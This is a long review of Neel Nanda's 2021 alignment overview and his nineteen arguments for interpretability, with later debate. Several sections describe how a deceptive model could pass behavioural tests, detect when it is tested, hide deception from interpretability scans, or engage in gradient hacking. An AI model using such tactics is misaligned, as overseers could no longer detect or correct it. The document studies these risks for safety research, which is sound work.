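# Neel Nanda's overview of AI alignment (2021) and his nineteen arguments for interpretability (2022)

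## Nanda's 2021 map of alignment research and how it held up

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, published an overview of the field on 15 December 2021. In March 2022 he followed it with a list of nineteen arguments for one part of the field, interpretability, which is the attempt to understand what goes on inside AI systems. In both texts, he considers which research on today's systems would lower the risk that far more powerful ones cause a catastrophe.

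These systems are neural networks, which are long series of simple calculations. Their results depend on millions or billions of numbers called parameters, which training gradually adjusts so that the outputs score better. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, and the parameters are not labelled, so developers can measure what a network does without knowing how it does it.

Alignment research in 2021 was small and scattered. Much of the safety work at company labs went into language models, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on basic concepts, and the work of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley included machines that learn what people want. In *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, Nanda (2021) wrote that he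 had spent a year trying to get into the field and had found it confusing. The post began as his capstone project for the first run of the AGI Safety Fellowship, which Richard Ngo organised and Evan Hubinger facilitated. Nanda cut a 25,000-word draft to 4,000 words for the post and hoped to publish the rest in instalments. He had spent about 70 hours on the project and received feedback from over 30 people.

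### Sorting research by its motive

Good surveys of the field already existed. Nanda's contribution was to arrange research by the reason for doing it, which meant asking how each piece of work was supposed to make AGI safe. He used "AGI" as a catch-all for "the kind of powerful AI that we care about". He found five kinds of answer to this question, which connects work that seems unrelated, such as a paper on decision theory and a language model that summarises text.

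Some researchers address threat models, working to block a specific way that AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. Others write agendas for building safe AGI, then look for flaws in them. Those who doubt that anyone can predict the right scenario favor robustly good approaches, which are meant to help in many scenarios. De-confusion researchers try to clarify concepts like "intelligence" and "values", because they think work that rests on muddled concepts is unreliable. Field-builders recruit and train researchers so that a capable community exists when the problem becomes clearer. Nanda acknowledged that plenty of work fits several categories.

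### The three threat models

The oldest is power-seeking AI, familiar from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the early writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose developers build an AGI that plans towards some large-scale goal, and the goal differs from theirs because nobody knows how to specify human values precisely. Staying switched on and gaining resources and influence would help with almost any such goal. A system that plans better than its developers then has a reason to pass every test they set until it is strong enough to take over, which researchers call a treacherous turn. Nanda found the case fairly persuasive, but he thought it applied only to an AI that outperforms the best humans at important tasks, makes plans, understands how power over people would help those plans, and has some incentive to seek that power. He was not worried about the language model GPT-3, because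 it did not make plans.

Nanda treated inner misalignment as a sub-case, one way to end up with such a system by accident. His analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproducing and produced creatures who want food, status and pleasure. Those wants led to children in the ancestral environment, but people now pursue them while using birth control.

Training may create the same gap in a neural network. It selects parameters by scoring the network's outputs, without inspecting how the network produces them. Many settings of the parameters score about equally well but may implement different algorithms, some of which may amount to pursuing a goal that nobody chose. Nanda's unpublished draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, distinguishes two bad outcomes. The network may have learned a stand-in for the intended goal that fails in new settings, which wide testing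 has a fair chance of exposing. Or it may be a deceptive model, which behaves well during training and testing so that it can pursue other goals later.

Testing is much weaker against deception, as the draft illustrates with an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A model could behave perfectly until it sees the two enormous prime factors of RSA-2048, a publicly known number. Testers can't show the model those factors because nobody has found them. Nanda called the likelihood of training producing such a model a total unknown. He thought this behavior might be too hard for a network to learn, or might be easy for any network with a rich enough picture of the world. The worry was still a major factor in his decision to work on interpretability.

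"You get what you measure" is a threat model from Christiano. Training requires a score, and simple things are far easier to score than the things people care about, so developers will train powerful systems on proxies, much as a government might aim at GDP when it wants prosperity. When a system optimises hard for a proxy, the proxy stops being a good measure of the goal, which is Goodhart's law. Companies already maximise profit, which is also a proxy, and society corrects for its flaws with taxes and pollution laws. Nanda gave three reasons why such corrections might fail with AI: the technology moves fast, its workings are opaque, and an economy that depends on it will be hard to change.

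Andrew Critch argued for the remaining case, coordination failures among many AIs. In this scenario, several actors get AGI at around the same time, and the norms and institutions that now keep the peace no longer fit the situation. Each system may give some weight to the harm it causes, but too little, as when a country burns fossil fuels and bears only a small share of the damage. Interactions between systems can also spiral out of control, as they did in the 2010 Flash Crash, when trading programs briefly wiped out trillions of dollars in market value. Nanda was least sure of this section and found no specific scenario compelling. He did think the problem was neglected, because nobody is clearly responsible for how different owners' systems interact, whereas an AGI's creator is clearly responsible for aligning it.

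### Agendas and the beliefs behind them

Nanda described three plans for building safe AGI. Christiano's plan, iterated distillation and amplification, starts with a weak assistant that people can check. It gives a person many copies of the assistant to solve harder problems with, then trains a less compute-intensive system to imitate that team. Repeating the cycle should raise ability step by step, while each new system only imitates something already aligned.

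AI safety via debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, has two evenly matched systems argue before a judge and rewards the winner. If truth is easier to argue for than falsehood, a human judge can get true answers from debaters far more capable than any human.

In Russell's assistance games, the machine's goal is to satisfy human preferences rather than pursue a fixed objective. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives it a reason to let a person switch it off, since the person may know something it doesn't.

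None of the three agendas was a finished plan, and Nanda presented them as confusions to explore and assumptions to test. For instance, he thought the key claim behind debate looked false for ordinary human debates, where rhetoric often wins, though cross-examination and careful judges might help. He at first called the three agendas the most prominent. After a reader asked why he hadn't included corrigibility (the property of a system that lets people correct it or shut it down), he changed the text to say that these were the three he knew most about.

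Alignment researchers choose very different work, and Nanda traced much of their disagreement to four key considerations: whether existing methods will scale up to AGI or some fundamental insight is missing, whether capabilities will grow smoothly or jump, how long AGI will take, and how hard alignment is. Researchers who expect AGI soon, from larger versions of current systems, will experiment on those systems, while those who expect it to take decades and a change of paradigm have more reason to clarify concepts and train students.

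### Why interpretability counted as robustly good

Nanda classed interpretability as one of the robustly good approaches, along with robustness (making systems behave sensibly on unfamiliar data) and forecasting. He meant mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's parameters and internal activity to work out the algorithms it has learned. His main example was the Circuits work of Chris Olah, whom he had just started working under at Anthropic. Olah's programme had found neurons in image networks that respond to recognisable things, and used one network's parameters to work out the algorithm it used to detect curves.

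Nanda said that "robustly good" approaches, such as interpretability, are less exposed to a single weak point. A case built on a threat model needs every premise to hold, and five independent premises that are each 80 per cent likely have only about a 33 per cent chance of all being true. The case for interpretability needs only one of its arguments to be right. If five independent arguments each have just a 20 per cent chance of being right, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one is. These numbers are illustrative, as Nanda gave none. He added that the reasoning is less rigorous, and that the downsides of a robustly good approach could still outweigh the benefits.

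His underlying intuition was that many risks come from people deploying systems they do not understand. He gave four reasons:

- If many sets of parameters perform equally well, looking inside may be the only way to tell an aligned network from a misaligned one.
- Actors who understand each other's powerful AIs may find it easier to cooperate.
- Inspection offers a last chance to catch a misaligned system before anyone deploys it.
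- Researchers could study real cases of misalignment in detail and use what they learn to fix the problem.

The four reasons are less independent than they look. The first and the last-chance check describe nearly the same use, and all four depend on what Nanda called an implicit assumption of the field, that a network can be understood at all. If that assumption is false, all four fail. The list of nineteen arguments he published three months later adds more reasons but still relies on the same assumption.

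### The dispute over "you get what you measure"

Within hours of the post appearing on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, a commenter named Mauricio asked why Nanda treated "you get what you measure" as separate from treacherous turns. A bad proxy can itself produce a system that deceives people and seizes power, and Mauricio argued that nobody had made a prominent case for catastrophe from bad proxies without such systems. In Christiano's own account, millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals eventually oppose attempts to fix the problem.

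Mauricio also asked why coordination failures belonged under alignment, if they can happen when every AI does what its user wants. Nanda's reply, on 26 December, answered only this second question. He suspected that the disagreement was about semantics. His aim was to reduce existential risk through technical research, and he counted any technical work that helped AIs cooperate as alignment. Christiano had used a narrower definition that same month on AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan's podcast, where he called a system aligned if it is trying to do what its makers want. A ruinous conflict between obedient AIs is not an alignment failure under that definition. Mauricio agreed that the point was mostly semantic but still preferred to use the term more narrowly.

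Under Nanda's second post, which covered threat models, a commenter returned to the question about proxies at greater length, this time to challenge his argument about lock-in. Nanda had compared AI to fossil fuels, which do visible harm but which economies cannot easily give up, and to social media, which a society would struggle to ban even if it decided it was harmful. The commenter objected that these examples explain why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using *misaligned* AI. People can correct a system without banning it. YouTube's recommendation algorithm began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. Another commenter agreed that misaligned power-seeking would be the main cause of lock-in.

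The objection succeeds on these examples. Fossil fuels are the strongest example for Nanda's category because they cause lasting harm without a scheming machine. But that harm is inseparable from the product, while a flawed objective can in principle be replaced. Nanda's better argument is opacity. If people cannot see that a proxy has drifted from what they want, they will not try to fix it, so the harm can continue without an AI resisting correction. This could do a great deal of harm, but people might notice the problem before the damage became irreversible, and Nanda himself called the step to existential risk "highly unclear".

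A later survey, *Threat Model Literature Review*, avoids this confusion by separating the technical fault from the way it leads to disaster. It classifies Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI under two faults, specification gaming (a system exploits a flawed objective) and goal misgeneralisation (a system learns a goal that goes wrong in new settings), both leading to disaster through misaligned power-seeking. The survey thus treats bad proxies and inner misalignment as two causes of the same danger, whereas Nanda had made bad proxies a threat model and inner misalignment a sub-case.

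When asked in the same thread whether others accepted his categories, Nanda guessed that they would find them "reasonable but controversial". He had doubts too. He was unsure about separating power-seeking from inner misalignment, because inner misalignment seemed the most likely way to get power-seeking. He thought assistance games might belong under a threat model, and that recursive reward modelling, Jan Leike's plan to break a hard-to-judge task into parts that people can judge, perhaps deserved a place among the agendas. He had also put reinforcement learning from human feedback under "you get what you measure", although it made up a large part of all alignment effort and might need its own heading. Sorting by motive had the drawback of making the method that took the most money and engineering time in the field hard to find on the map.

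### How the map aged

Newcomers found the overview useful, and at least one later introduction to the field adopted most of its breakdown, on the ground that a good scheme should explain why researchers expect their work to help. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* lists it among earlier overviews but goes through the field group by group, describing the problem each group works on, its approach and its size. Such a directory is easier to check than an account of motives, but it goes out of date faster.

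Nanda published only two posts of the sequence, and the full draft now has the status "Partially published, the rest abandoned, extremely out of date".

The habit of starting from threat models lasted. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) described how, in her AI safety job at Google DeepMind, she repeatedly had to explain to executives and other companies "What are we actually worried about". The list of threats changed, however. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety, which lists Nanda as a contributor, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Power-seeking, inner misalignment and most of "you get what you measure" fall under misalignment. Coordination failures resemble structural risks, which the paper largely leaves to institutions and norms. Mistakes are close to the accidents Nanda discussed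 under robustness.

Nanda's map has no category for misuse. He explained the value of robustness by pointing out that the operators are not malicious, and his draft mentions assassination drones and faked videos only as things that could upset cooperation between states and erode public trust. Misuse is missing partly because he set aside policy and governance as subjects he knew "embarrassingly little about". In a later talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo said that the speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are, but all counted at least misuse and misalignment. He then argued for dropping the distinction between them.

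The draft also omits dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Under forecasting, Nanda covers when capabilities will arrive, and the closest he comes to these evaluations is wishing for safety benchmarks for large language models, "eg testing for deception". DeepMind's approach relies on dangerous-capability evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger protection against misuse.

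Nanda's draft included an idea that later became central, but the published overview left it out. Under the heading "Limited AI", he listed research on keeping control of an AGI "no matter how aligned or misaligned it is", for example by confining it or limiting its side effects. DeepMind's 2025 paper uses a version of this as its second line of defence, with monitoring and access controls that should limit the harm if training has failed to produce an aligned model.

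## The nineteen arguments for interpretability

On 11 March 2022 Nanda posted *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which lists nineteen arguments he had heard for why interpretability might reduce existential risk. Most entries are a sentence or two long, and he later estimated that he spent one to three hours on the post. He called the thoughts "scattered and early stage" and stressed that they were his own, not Anthropic's. He had not thought hard about the categories, and some overlapped so much that he expected he could shorten the list. He credited several arguments to a post by Evan Hubinger on Chris Olah's views.

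### What Olah had already argued

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) is Hubinger's interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. It lists four benefits of interpretability, in Olah's order of importance.

Auditing came first, and Olah called it a mulligan, golf's term for a second try at a bad shot. Before deploying a system, developers examine what it has learned, and if they find a dangerous proxy, they throw the system out and train another. His team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger added that the mulligan helps as long as the system is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

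Nanda next argues that engineers who know why their models work could improve them deliberately instead of by trial and error, and would know more about how the models fail. Interpretability would also let people give feedback on how a model reached its answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and his co-authors had already noted the danger that a model trained to look right in an interface may learn to fool the people using it.

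Olah's last idea was to build microscopes instead of agents. A microscope AI never acts in the world. People train it on data, look inside and use what it has learned. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give users the linguistic knowledge inside the model rather than translations. Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, so he was mostly betting on the other three benefits.

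Unlike many people in AI safety, he believed very strong interpretability was possible. He pictured researchers turning a network back into readable code that was faithful to the original, though perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. He also expected networks to become easier to interpret as they improved, because weak networks lack the capacity for full concepts and rely on muddled ones. He thought this trend would stop around human level, as models moved on to concepts alien to people.

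### How understanding would lower the risk

Nanda's list falls into six groups according to what people would do with their understanding of a model. The numbers in brackets are his.

The most direct use of interpretability is to check a model for misalignment. Auditing (3) is the last-chance check on a finished system from Nanda's 2021 overview, Olah's "mulligan". Auditing for deception (4) checks only for deception. Nanda considered this much easier, and thought it might be possible even if researchers could only look at random parts of a model and identify some features and circuits. (A circuit is a group of connected neurons that carries out a recognisable step of the computation.) He saw it as the argument that would apply if interpretability proved harder than he hoped. Intervening on training (18) involves checking the model earlier, when a misaligned model may not yet be able to hide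 its misalignment. Stopping a bad run early also saves money, so the developer can afford more attempts with other methods or starting parameters, and the models that pass the checks are more likely to be aligned.

Interpretability could also help by improving research. Nanda called it a force-multiplier on alignment research (1), because an experimenter who can trace a misaligned answer through the network gets much richer data than one who sees only the answer and has to guess at its cause. Predicting future systems (2) depends on finding general principles of how networks work and how they change with size. His example was induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They form abruptly, which suggests that models may gain some abilities rapidly during training. Forecasting discontinuities (17) applies such knowledge to sudden jumps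 in a model's capabilities or alignment, so that developers could expect them, or at least notice them before deployment.

Interpretability research could also produce evidence for or against threat models (6). Researchers would look inside existing models for faults that theorists have predicted, such as inner misalignment. Nanda thought a real example would help convince sceptics and draw more people into the work. If alignment proves very hard, examples of deceptive models that seem aligned would make it easier to agree on a slowdown.

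Four of the arguments are about changing how developers train models. People who rate only a model's answers will reward right answers equally, whether the model reached them for good or bad reasons. Improving human feedback (7) means using interpretability tools so that they can reward the reasons too. Informed oversight (8) adds a check on the system in each round of a scheme like iterated amplification, so that a misaligned system does not help build the next one. Nanda admitted that 7 and 8 overlap a lot.

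Putting interpretability tools in the loss function (9) would make the check automatic. The loss is the score that training tries to lower, so adding a tool's reading to it can penalise signs of deception directly. In the ambitious version, no amount of optimisation can produce a deceptive model that evades detection. A more modest version only makes evading detection harder, so that training is more likely to produce an aligned model.

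Eliciting latent knowledge (19), which Nanda credited to Tao Lin, concerns models with knowledge that people cannot check. Such a model's answers might reflect that knowledge, or they might reflect what a person would believe. The proposal is to train for the shortest possible explanation of the model's behaviour. To answer from its own knowledge, the model only has to read it off, while to imitate a person it must also work out what that person would think, which should take longer to explain. This is one of the more speculative arguments, because it needs a way to measure explanation length and because a person's crude beliefs may sometimes be simpler to compute than the truth.

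The arguments about coordination and rules depend on people outside the company. The argument that actors can cooperate if they can interpret each other's systems (5) also appears in the 2021 overview. If interpretability becomes easy enough, people may expect it as part of a company's due diligence before release (10). Regulators could write more effective rules if they or the companies had tools to audit models for compliance (11). All three arguments require tools that work, and cooperation also requires rivals to give each other access to systems that they guard against theft.

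Two of the three cultural arguments come from Olah's hopes for the field. If machine-learning researchers come to value understanding their models, they should learn more about how models fail and how to avoid it (12), and become more aware of how little they understand (13). Olah compared this to bridge building, where someone who has seen a structural analysis will notice when one is missing, unlike someone who has only seen builders pile up wood. But *Impact stories for model internals*, a 2023 exercise inspired by Nanda's list, warns that progress in interpretability could instead create a false sense of security.

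In the third cultural argument, Nanda asked "do we even need a theory of impact?" (14), and in what world it would not help to understand how black-box systems work. One candidate, from Hubinger's account, is a world where understanding helps companies build more powerful models sooner. Olah accepted that it probably would, but bet that the benefits would be larger. In his view, the speed-up depends on whether design based on understanding can beat automated trial and error, and if it can, developers also gain a safer way to build models.

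The last two arguments involve using AI differently. Microscope AI (15) would let people learn how a system does a complex task and then do the task themselves, without deploying an agent. When a reader suggested that interpretability could supercharge science by extracting what models have learned, Nanda placed the idea under this argument. Companies have instead deployed agents. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes models that have strong abilities for long autonomous technical work and that people increasingly rely on to write high-stakes code.

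Training AIs to interpret other AIs (16) could reduce the human labour that interpretability requires. If developers can align systems of about human level, those systems could interpret more powerful ones. Hubinger had similarly suggested that an overseer with AI help might understand networks whose concepts are too alien for unaided people. Both ideas assume a trustworthy AI assistant, so they help only once someone has solved a smaller version of the alignment problem.

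### A model that passes every test

A model that passes every behavioural test may be aligned, or it may be deceptive and able to tell when people are testing it. Five of Nanda's arguments address this problem, and they require very different things from interpretability tools.

A full audit (3) has to rule out a hidden goal. The auditors need to understand nearly everything in the model that could affect its behaviour, because the goal might be in a part they don't understand. Hubinger excluded this case from Olah's mulligan because a deceptive model may work against the tools.

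Auditing for deception (4) requires less, because even a partial search could succeed with some luck. The auditors might look for a feature that becomes active when the model classifies its situation as a test, then check whether that feature makes it conceal something. The feature alone would not show deception, since an aligned model may also detect tests. *Impact stories for model internals* explains that even a hacky method is useful if it finds a dangerous property, but a search that finds nothing must be extremely thorough before anyone can rely on it. An audit like this can therefore give the company a reason to stop a release, but little reason to go ahead.

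Researchers who want evidence on threat models (6) care less about any one model than about whether training produces deception at all. They need to explain one deceptive mechanism well enough to convince sceptics, but they can leave the rest of the network unexplained. Finding no deception in one model is only weak evidence that the threat is unreal.

The company could only put interpretability tools in the loss function (9) during training, so this could help with the next model but not this one. A deception detector would score the new model throughout training, and the company would penalise whatever the detector flagged. Nobody would have to understand the whole model. But the penalty could either remove the deception or teach the model to hide it, so the detector would have to stay accurate even as the model was trained against it.

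With intervention on training (18), the company would have inspected the model at intervals during training. The inspectors would need to recognise a misaligned goal in an early and perhaps unfamiliar form, but the model would be less able to hide it. Nanda hoped to catch misalignment before a model could obscure its reasoning or attempt gradient hacking (manipulating its own training). Inspections could still miss deception that appeared late or suddenly.

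Only the full audit needs something close to the complete, readable program that Olah imagined. The other four could work with partial understanding, so Nanda's list does not depend on the most ambitious form of interpretability succeeding. But the company most wants to know that this model is safe to release, and only a full audit could show that.

### How a small group ranked the arguments

Nanda ran a small discussion group whose members rated each argument out of ten. He published the resulting ranking but warned that the ratings were "very off-the-cuff hot takes" that readers should not take seriously or expect the participants to stand by.

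| Group | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Checking a model | Auditing for deception (4): 2nd; auditing (3): 3rd; intervening on training (18): 6th |
| Better research | Force-multiplier (1): 1st; evidence on threat models (6): 4th; predicting future systems (2): 7th; forecasting discontinuities (17): 11th |
| Better training | Informed oversight (8): 5th; human feedback (7): 8th; eliciting latent knowledge (19): 10th; tools in the loss function (9): 13th |
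| Using AI differently | AIs that interpret AIs (16): 9th; microscope AI (15): 17th |
| Coordination and rules | Norm setting (10): 12th; regulation (11): 18th; cooperation (5): 19th |
| Culture | Better understanding of failures (12): 14th; no theory needed (14): 15th; awareness of ignorance (13): 16th |

The top-ranked argument needs the fewest assumptions, since any insight that helps an alignment researcher counts. No argument in the groups on rules or culture placed above twelfth, although the fourth-placed argument, evidence on threat models, works partly by changing people's minds. Auditing a finished model was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments. Some participants preferred to use the tools during training, yet using them in the loss function ranked only thirteenth, which is another reason not to rely on the exact order.

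### Norms and regulation by late 2026

Norm setting and regulation are among the easier arguments to check, because companies and governments write their rules down.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission due a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can follow a voluntary code to comply. The code's chapter on systemic risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, does not mention interpretability. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers can use all of these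 methods without examining a model's internals.

The code does leave room for interpretability. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including "as appropriate" its activations and gradients, which are the kind of internal data interpretability researchers use. The code also lists a lack of explainability or transparency as a possible source of risk. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. If interpretability became the best way to do that, the existing wording could arguably require it. So far, the code's specific provisions on model reasoning concern the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

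Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version of 8 July), does include interpretability in the company's plans for when AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. These plans include alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". The policy's recommendations for the whole industry do not mention interpretability. They call for a strong argument that a developer's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, probably supported by monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive.

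In February 2026, Anthropic also set itself a nearer goal of assessing its models with both interpretability and other techniques by 1 October. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that interpretability was to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal, compared with high confidence in the other parts, and noted that interpretability work on a new model might not finish before the release. That is a practical problem for auditing (3), because an audit that ends after deployment is too late to give the developer a second try.

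On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal while it reconsidered which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and that all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes on new models) include evidence from it. In the update, Anthropic did not say whether this evidence added anything to behavioural tests, which was the standard it had set.

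Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not make interpretability a separate principle in his proposals for legislation either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei did write that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it.

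Norm setting (10) has therefore come partly true at one company, which uses interpretability before release but does not ask the rest of the industry to do so. These documents contain less evidence for regulation (11). Nanda claimed that auditing tools would make better rules possible, and the EU adopted rules that rely mainly on other methods. This does not refute him, since a regulator can hardly require a technique that may not be ready by the release date and cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

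### Nanda's later review

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a long critique of the post in August 2023, and Nanda reviewed the post himself some time later. He thought he could have written a better and more robust post, and he considered some of the arguments much more important than others. He was still very satisfied with what a few hours' work had achieved. He had wanted to argue that interpretability can help in many ways, and he thought this point "basically stands".

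Nanda was undecided about how much researchers should think about theories of impact from day to day, and how much they should simply do good science and pursue the easiest useful results. Either way, he preferred having several arguments in mind to "carefully back-chaining from a specific and fragile theory of change", which means choosing one route to success and planning backwards from it.

That is a sensible attitude to research whose results are hard to predict, but it makes the case for interpretability difficult to test, because a critic who refutes one argument still faces eighteen others. It also gives researchers little help in choosing a project. Certifying a model as safe requires tools that cover almost all of it, while convincing sceptics that deception is real may require explaining only one mechanism.

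## Objections from 2022 and 2023, and the replies

The earliest dispute about the nineteen arguments appears in Nanda's own post. He was much more excited than other members of his discussion group about auditing a finished model, and more sceptical than they were about using interpretability tools during training.

### Auditing a model or training with the tools

Ordinary training scores a model's outputs, so the model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. Nanda reasoned that even a very sophisticated deceptive model, whose outputs showed no sign of deception, might be easy to catch by looking inside. If sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he wrote, he would have no clue how to think deceptive thoughts that evaded their tools. But if developers add a tool's readings to the training score, the model gets that feedback, and Nanda doubted that the tool would keep working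 under that training pressure.

The other side thought a model that expects a scan might not find it so hard to avoid thoughts that reveal deception. It could get into the habit of acting on stored conclusions without re-examining them. In rare moments of deception it would produce a batch of conclusions that lead to harmful actions, and a scan at almost any other time would find nothing. They also thought training pressure could prevent such a model from arising at all. Training has to pass through crude deceivers, which could not fool the tool, to reach sophisticated ones that might. Penalising the crude ones may move training towards honest models instead. This works only if deception develops gradually and the tool can already detect its early forms.

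A commenter thought Nanda's analogy was backwards, because a very capable model is more like an adult whose mind five-year-olds are reading, and the adult would have a pretty good idea how to evade them. The commenter also doubted that companies would take an audit's warnings seriously, and thought they might put the tool in the loss function and release the model once the loss went down. Nanda's point about feedback still holds if the analogy is reversed, but a capable model may not need feedback if it can work out what its auditors are looking for.

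### Shah's argument about what an audit changes

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, also preferred to use the tools in training, mainly because he doubted that an audit would change the outcome. If the model is fine, it would have been fine without an audit. If the audit shows that the model would cause a catastrophe, the company does not deploy it, and a less careful competitor causes the catastrophe with a similar model. To help, the audit has to change what other developers do. For that to work, people must have been uncertain about the danger, the tools must produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the extra time gained must be what prevents the catastrophe. Tools used in training only need to prevent deception that would otherwise have arisen.

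Whether a tool is better used for auditing or in training depends on how likely each use is to work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ordinary training would produce a deceptive model, and Shah's three conditions for auditing have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. An audit then prevents the catastrophe with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. If using the tool in training has a 0.3 chance of removing the deception, training is three times as likely to work as auditing. If the chance is only 0.05, because models usually learn to hide from the tool, auditing is twice as likely to work. Shah acknowledged that counting conditions is not enough without their probabilities. His argument therefore depends on whether training against a tool removes deception or hides it, the question that divided Nanda's group.

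A model that had learned in training to hide deception from a tool would also hide it from a later audit with the same tool. A company could keep a second, independent tool out of training and use it only for the audit. With the more optimistic of the invented numbers, the combined chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.37. Shah suggested such a combination, and said he would choose the training loop only if he had to rely on a single option.

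Charlie Steiner, another commenter, questioned whether the second try that Olah had hoped for would help. He argued that a developer who does not understand what went wrong will probably get the same result when training a new model. Steiner thought audits suited developers who were already confident in their methods and wanted quality control. In reply to Shah, a reader suggested that a company with a large lead would have time to try again, and that rivals might listen if the company reported that a training approach kept producing unsafe models.

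In March 2023 Shah added that his comment had understated the value of auditing. If rivals know that a company audits its models deeply, they may worry less that it will deploy something risky, and so be less likely to race it. He had no strong opinion on how this would turn out, but this possibility means an audit could be useful even when it finds nothing wrong. His original argument had counted such an audit as worthless.

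### Whether other methods work better

The broadest attack was Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023). Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, started with a critique of Nanda's list and extended it to the whole case for interpretability in large models. He deliberately overstated his claims to provoke discussion of precise points.

Segerie's central claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without it. People who audited language models prompted them and judged the answers. Interpretability had not helped anyone find jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, Segerie thought it would most likely have found it through ordinary prompting. To promote cooperation between developers,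 he recommended working directly on governance.

To guard against deception, Segerie wanted to keep models reasoning in readable English. Fabien Roger had proposed the hypothesis that a network could not take over the world in a single pass through its layers, without writing out any of its plan. Roger gave this a 20 per cent chance of being true, and Segerie about 60 per cent. If it is true, people can monitor what the model writes, which Segerie considered far easier than reading its internal activity.

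Evan Hubinger replied in the comments on Segerie's post. Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but Hubinger thought the alternatives were even harder. A model doesn't have to write out its deception legibly, and if it did, training it not to might only make it better at hiding. Interpretability might instead let developers select for the kinds of thinking they want. He also thought good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability.

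Hubinger was right that detecting a model's deception does not tell developers how to remove it. But his remedy involves training against an interpretability tool, which could teach the model to hide in the same way. Segerie's objection does not defeat the arguments for auditing either, because a second method can catch what the first one misses. It does mean that interpretability tools have to be compared with prompting, and that a tool that finds only what prompting finds deserves little priority.

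### Deception without a plot, and the list of features

Segerie could not see how looking at random parts of a model would help auditors catch deception. Researchers had traced the circuit that GPT-2, a small early language model, uses to complete a sentence with the right name, but this taught them nothing about deception. Ngo called this objection a strawman, arguing that nobody can see how a technique would work before someone invents it.

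Segerie also raised a stronger objection, taken from Hubinger, that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for finding itself in a jungle. The model may have concluded only that doing what a watchful overseer wants is a good way to gain influence. Some of a model's thinking can also happen outside it. If a model follows a recipe book, people who look only at the model will not learn what it will cook.

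Searching a model for thoughts about deceiving people might reveal them if they exist, but finding none cannot show that the model is safe.

A more thorough approach, called enumerative safety, is to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Segerie thought it was "doomed from the start". If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the system may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Dangerous abilities also combine many harmless parts. A model's awareness of its situation might draw on features for the date, its location and what its users need, and removing those would make it less useful. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, also makes the search impractical. Auditors would have to check combinations of neurons rather than individual ones, and there are far too many combinations.

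Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the post, expected a full explanation of a trillion-parameter model to take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He wanted explanations good enough to rebuild a model that performs as if it had received 90 per cent of the original's training compute. He thought Olah's well-known work on curve detectors probably achieved well under 10 per cent by this measure for the part it studied. Greenblatt was talking about mechanistic interpretability, and thought higher-level methods could be useful without such ambitious success.

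The objection to enumerative safety holds against a full audit (3) that is only a list of features, because even a complete list would leave out how the features work together and what the model does with them. Abram Demski, who read the post to see if it would talk him out of interpretability work, agreed with this criticism. The post mostly failed to dissuade him, because much of the rest amounted to a complaint that existing work was unimpressive, and researchers could do better.

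### Explaining things after the fact

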